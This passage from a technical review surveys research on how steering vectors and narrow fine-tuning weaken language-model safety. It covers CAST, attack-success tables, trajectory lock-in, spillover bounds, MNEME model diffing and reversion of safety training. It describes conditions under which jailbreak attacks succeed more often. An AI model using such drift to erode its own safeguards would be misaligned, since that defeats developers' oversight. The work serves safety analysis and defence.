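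On its own, that goal would produce a model that refuses everything, so CAST adds two conditions. On prompts about the steered behavior, the model's next-token probabilities must stay close to those under the original vector. On harmless requests, refusal words must not become more probable than they are without steering. Each condition has a penalty whose weight rises while it is violated and falls once it is met, so the researchers don't have to choose the weights in advance.

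The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over three steered behaviors and seven kinds of test.

| | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| CAST | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The vectors still had their intended effect, which averaged between 88 and 113 percent of its original size in the three models. False refusals barely changed on everyday requests and rose by at most about 4 points on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

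On the smaller Qwen model, the original vectors raised the attack success rate by 10.5 points. Removing exactly the component responsible would return the rate to its unsteered level of 24.5 percent, but CAST lowered it to 15.7 percent, so it must have done more than remove damage. One reason is that the search continues to reward refusal after the steered model has reached the unsteered level.

There is also a geometric reason, which is that removing a freely chosen component from a vector can add a component in another direction. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0) and refusal lies along the perpendicular direction (0, 1). Removing the steering vector's component along (0.8, −0.6) leaves (0.36, 0.48). Rescaled to its original length, the vector is (0.6, 0.8), which points mostly toward refusal. By choosing which component to remove, a search can turn a vector to any direction less than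 90 degrees from the original.

If CAST had only turned the vectors toward refusal, subtracting them would make the models less safe. Li and Kasneci tested both signs, so we can apply the sign-reversal test to their results. The table gives the change in attack success, in points, compared with no steering. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Directional part | Shared part |
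|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion: original | +10.5 | −7.6 | +9.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen, 7 billion: CAST | −7.3 | −15.8 | +4.2 | −11.6 |
| Qwen, 14 billion: original | +17.8 | −5.0 | +11.4 | +6.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion: CAST | −1.4 | −7.4 | +3.0 | −4.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion: original | +11.0 | +3.4 | +3.8 | +7.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion: CAST | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

(For the smaller Qwen model, the results for individual tests average to a fall of 7.3 points, slightly less than the 8.8 points in the overall figures.)

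CAST reduced the directional part in every model, as removing a harmful component should. In the Qwen models it also made the shared part clearly negative, so attacks succeeded less often whether the vector was added or subtracted. A simple push toward refusal would not have this effect in both directions. Li and Kasneci trained the direction on positive and negative doses together and rewarded extra refusal at both, so the search probably added this protection. That helps anyone who wants to steer safely, but it weakens the claim that the original vectors contained a separate harmful part. The Llama result looks more like removal without added protection, though the starting rate was only 1.5 percent and could not have fallen much.

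How well the harmful part can be separated also depends on the two conditions. When Li and Kasneci dropped both for one behavior in the Llama model, false refusals rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed. They describe the component as separable but tightly entangled with the steering effect and with appropriate refusals.

### Fine-tuning along a shared curve

Damage from fine-tuning can also follow a predictable path. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (ICML 2026) reports that, under fixed training conditions, progress on a narrow task and the loss of general ability move together along one low-dimensional curve. Many techniques meant to stabilize training only change how fast a model moves along this curve. The paper calls this *trajectory lock-in*.

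Suppose the company's model starts with warnings in 40 percent of its answers and 92 percent accuracy in arithmetic. During fine-tuning, warnings rise to 50 percent and then 65, while accuracy falls to 90 percent and then 85. With a lower learning rate, the same number of training steps might bring the model only to 50 percent warnings and 90 percent accuracy. If the engineers then kept training until 65 percent of the answers had warnings, accuracy would still fall to 85 percent. Engineers should therefore compare recipes at equal success on the task, because at equal numbers of steps, a recipe that only changes the model more slowly can appear to do less damage.

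The paper also finds that how far the weights move is a poor measure of damage, since updates of similar length can affect general ability very differently. The update left the curve only when it shifted toward directions in which the training loss has lower curvature.

Checking an update's direction at the start of training may not be enough to preserve safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the directions in weight space to which safety is most sensitive rotate as the weights change. An update that starts at right angles to them can therefore harm safety later, even though a calculation on the base model would have predicted almost no harm.

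### Why a local change spreads

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, explain mathematically why training on a few examples changes answers elsewhere. The simplest case is a model whose output is w · x, where w is its weights and x is the input. To change the output for one example x₁ by an amount r, gradient descent makes the smallest change that works:

Δw = r x₁ / |x₁|²

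The output for any other input x then changes by

r (x₁ · x) / |x₁|²

This is the same kind of overlap that made the painkiller edit affect another drug. If x₁ is (2, 0) and the output should rise by 1, the weights change by (0.5, 0). This change raises the output for the input (6, 3) by 3, which is three times the intended correction, even though (6, 3) is not close to x₁.

In a nonlinear model, the place of x is taken by the gradient, a list of how strongly the output responds to each weight. Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average squared change in the other outputs, which they call *spillover*. As long as the weights move only slightly, spillover is at least proportional to

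(overlap × size of the correction)²

The overlap is the average response of the other inputs to a unit step in whichever direction affects them least, among the directions that the training examples can produce. Keeping the weights close to the base model doesn't lower the overlap. In a small attention model, a penalty on weight changes made the weights move much less, but spillover remained large where the overlap was large.

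The theory helps explain why small updates have side effects, but it isn't yet much use for predicting them in the company's model. The bound weakens as the number of training examples grows, and the company used several thousand conversations. The experiments cover only linear and other very small models. One experiment shows that spillover can grow as the other inputs get farther from the training examples, but it increases the distance by making those inputs larger, which in a linear model increases every change in the output anyway. A bound on a squared change doesn't show the direction of the change, so the engineers can't use it to predict whether a model will become more or less careful.

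### Naming the damage by comparing two models

The engineers have to look at the fine-tuned model itself to learn what changed. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi et al., 2025) does this without choosing a behavior in advance. Its method, MNEME, runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same unrelated text, breaks both sets of activations down into a single list of features, and keeps the features that became stronger or weaker. A language model then describes each of these features and assigns it to a subject, such as chemistry or law.

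In their main test, Kassem and colleagues made three models forget dangerous knowledge, then tried to identify the MMLU subjects on which the models had become worse. MNEME found 96 and 92 percent of these subjects for two Llama models. For the third model, the figure is 88 percent in the paper's chart and 98 in its text. Picking subjects at random found 47 percent, and GPT-4o, which had to guess the subjects related to the forgotten material, found 41 to 47. MNEME could therefore detect losses from the activations even where they weren't obvious from the topic.

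The paper calls these figures accuracy, but its formula gives the share of damaged subjects that MNEME flagged. A method that flagged every subject would score 100 percent. The figures show that MNEME misses few damaged subjects, but without the number of false alarms, we can't tell how often its warnings are correct.

The advantage also disappeared in a test of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which can make a model less safe. MNEME identified 92.9 percent of the harmful changes, and GPT-4o's guesses identified 94.1 percent. Looking inside the model added nothing, presumably because this side effect was already well known.

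### Drift back toward earlier training

Training on unrelated data could also have side effects that move a model toward the same behavior. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training and bring back abilities that developers had made it unlearn. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) hypothesizes that early training leaves a persistent direction in the weights, and that later fine-tuning tends to move the model back along it. The loss of safety would then be a return to older behavior, and one could predict it without knowing what the new data are about.

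The hypothesis fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on general-purpose datasets made models more harmful. In their control, Llama trained on its own answers and became barely more harmful. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the weights may not have moved far. Reversion may be common, but the DG-Hard experiments include a clearer exception, in which one Qwen model refused harmful requests more often after training on medical questions than before.

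The company could look for reversion directly if it had the weights from before safety training. It would subtract them from the base model's weights to get the change made by safety training, then compute the cosine between that change and its own weight delta. Two unrelated updates to a billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so a cosine consistently near −0.01 would be strong evidence of reversion. The reversion might still do little harm, because only a hundredth of the update's length would point opposite to the safety-training change, unless safety is unusually sensitive to that direction.

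### Four ways to misread a side effect

These results, together with the earlier ones, suggest four ways in which a division into signal and noise can mislead:

- Opposite effects can cancel in an average, as with the medicine and lease prompts in the ten-prompt example. The original steering vectors for the smaller Qwen model raised attack success by 10.5 points when added and lowered it by 7.6 when subtracted. The average of the two is only 1.4 points, which would make steering look almost harmless.

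- Damage can have its own direction. An engineer who sees a loss of general ability in one narrow fine-tuning run may put it down to bad luck and train again. If the loss lies on a shared curve, the next run will have it too, at the same level of success on the task.

- An effect can change its kind with the dose. At a dose of 2, Yap's vector for tool use made the model more passive, and the share of tasks on which it took no action rose from 38 to 58 percent. At a dose of 3, that share fell to 26 percent and the average number of actions tripled. The autonomy vector worked well at 2 and 3, but at 5 the model took no action on any task. The low-dose gains in SteerScope are another example. One dose, or a straight line through several, can't reveal such changes.

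- The answer can depend on the score. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in models with and without fine-tuning. In the models without it, steering reduced stereotypical answers, as intended. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly reduced answers that had nothing to do with the stereotype, and the aggregate scores hid the difference.
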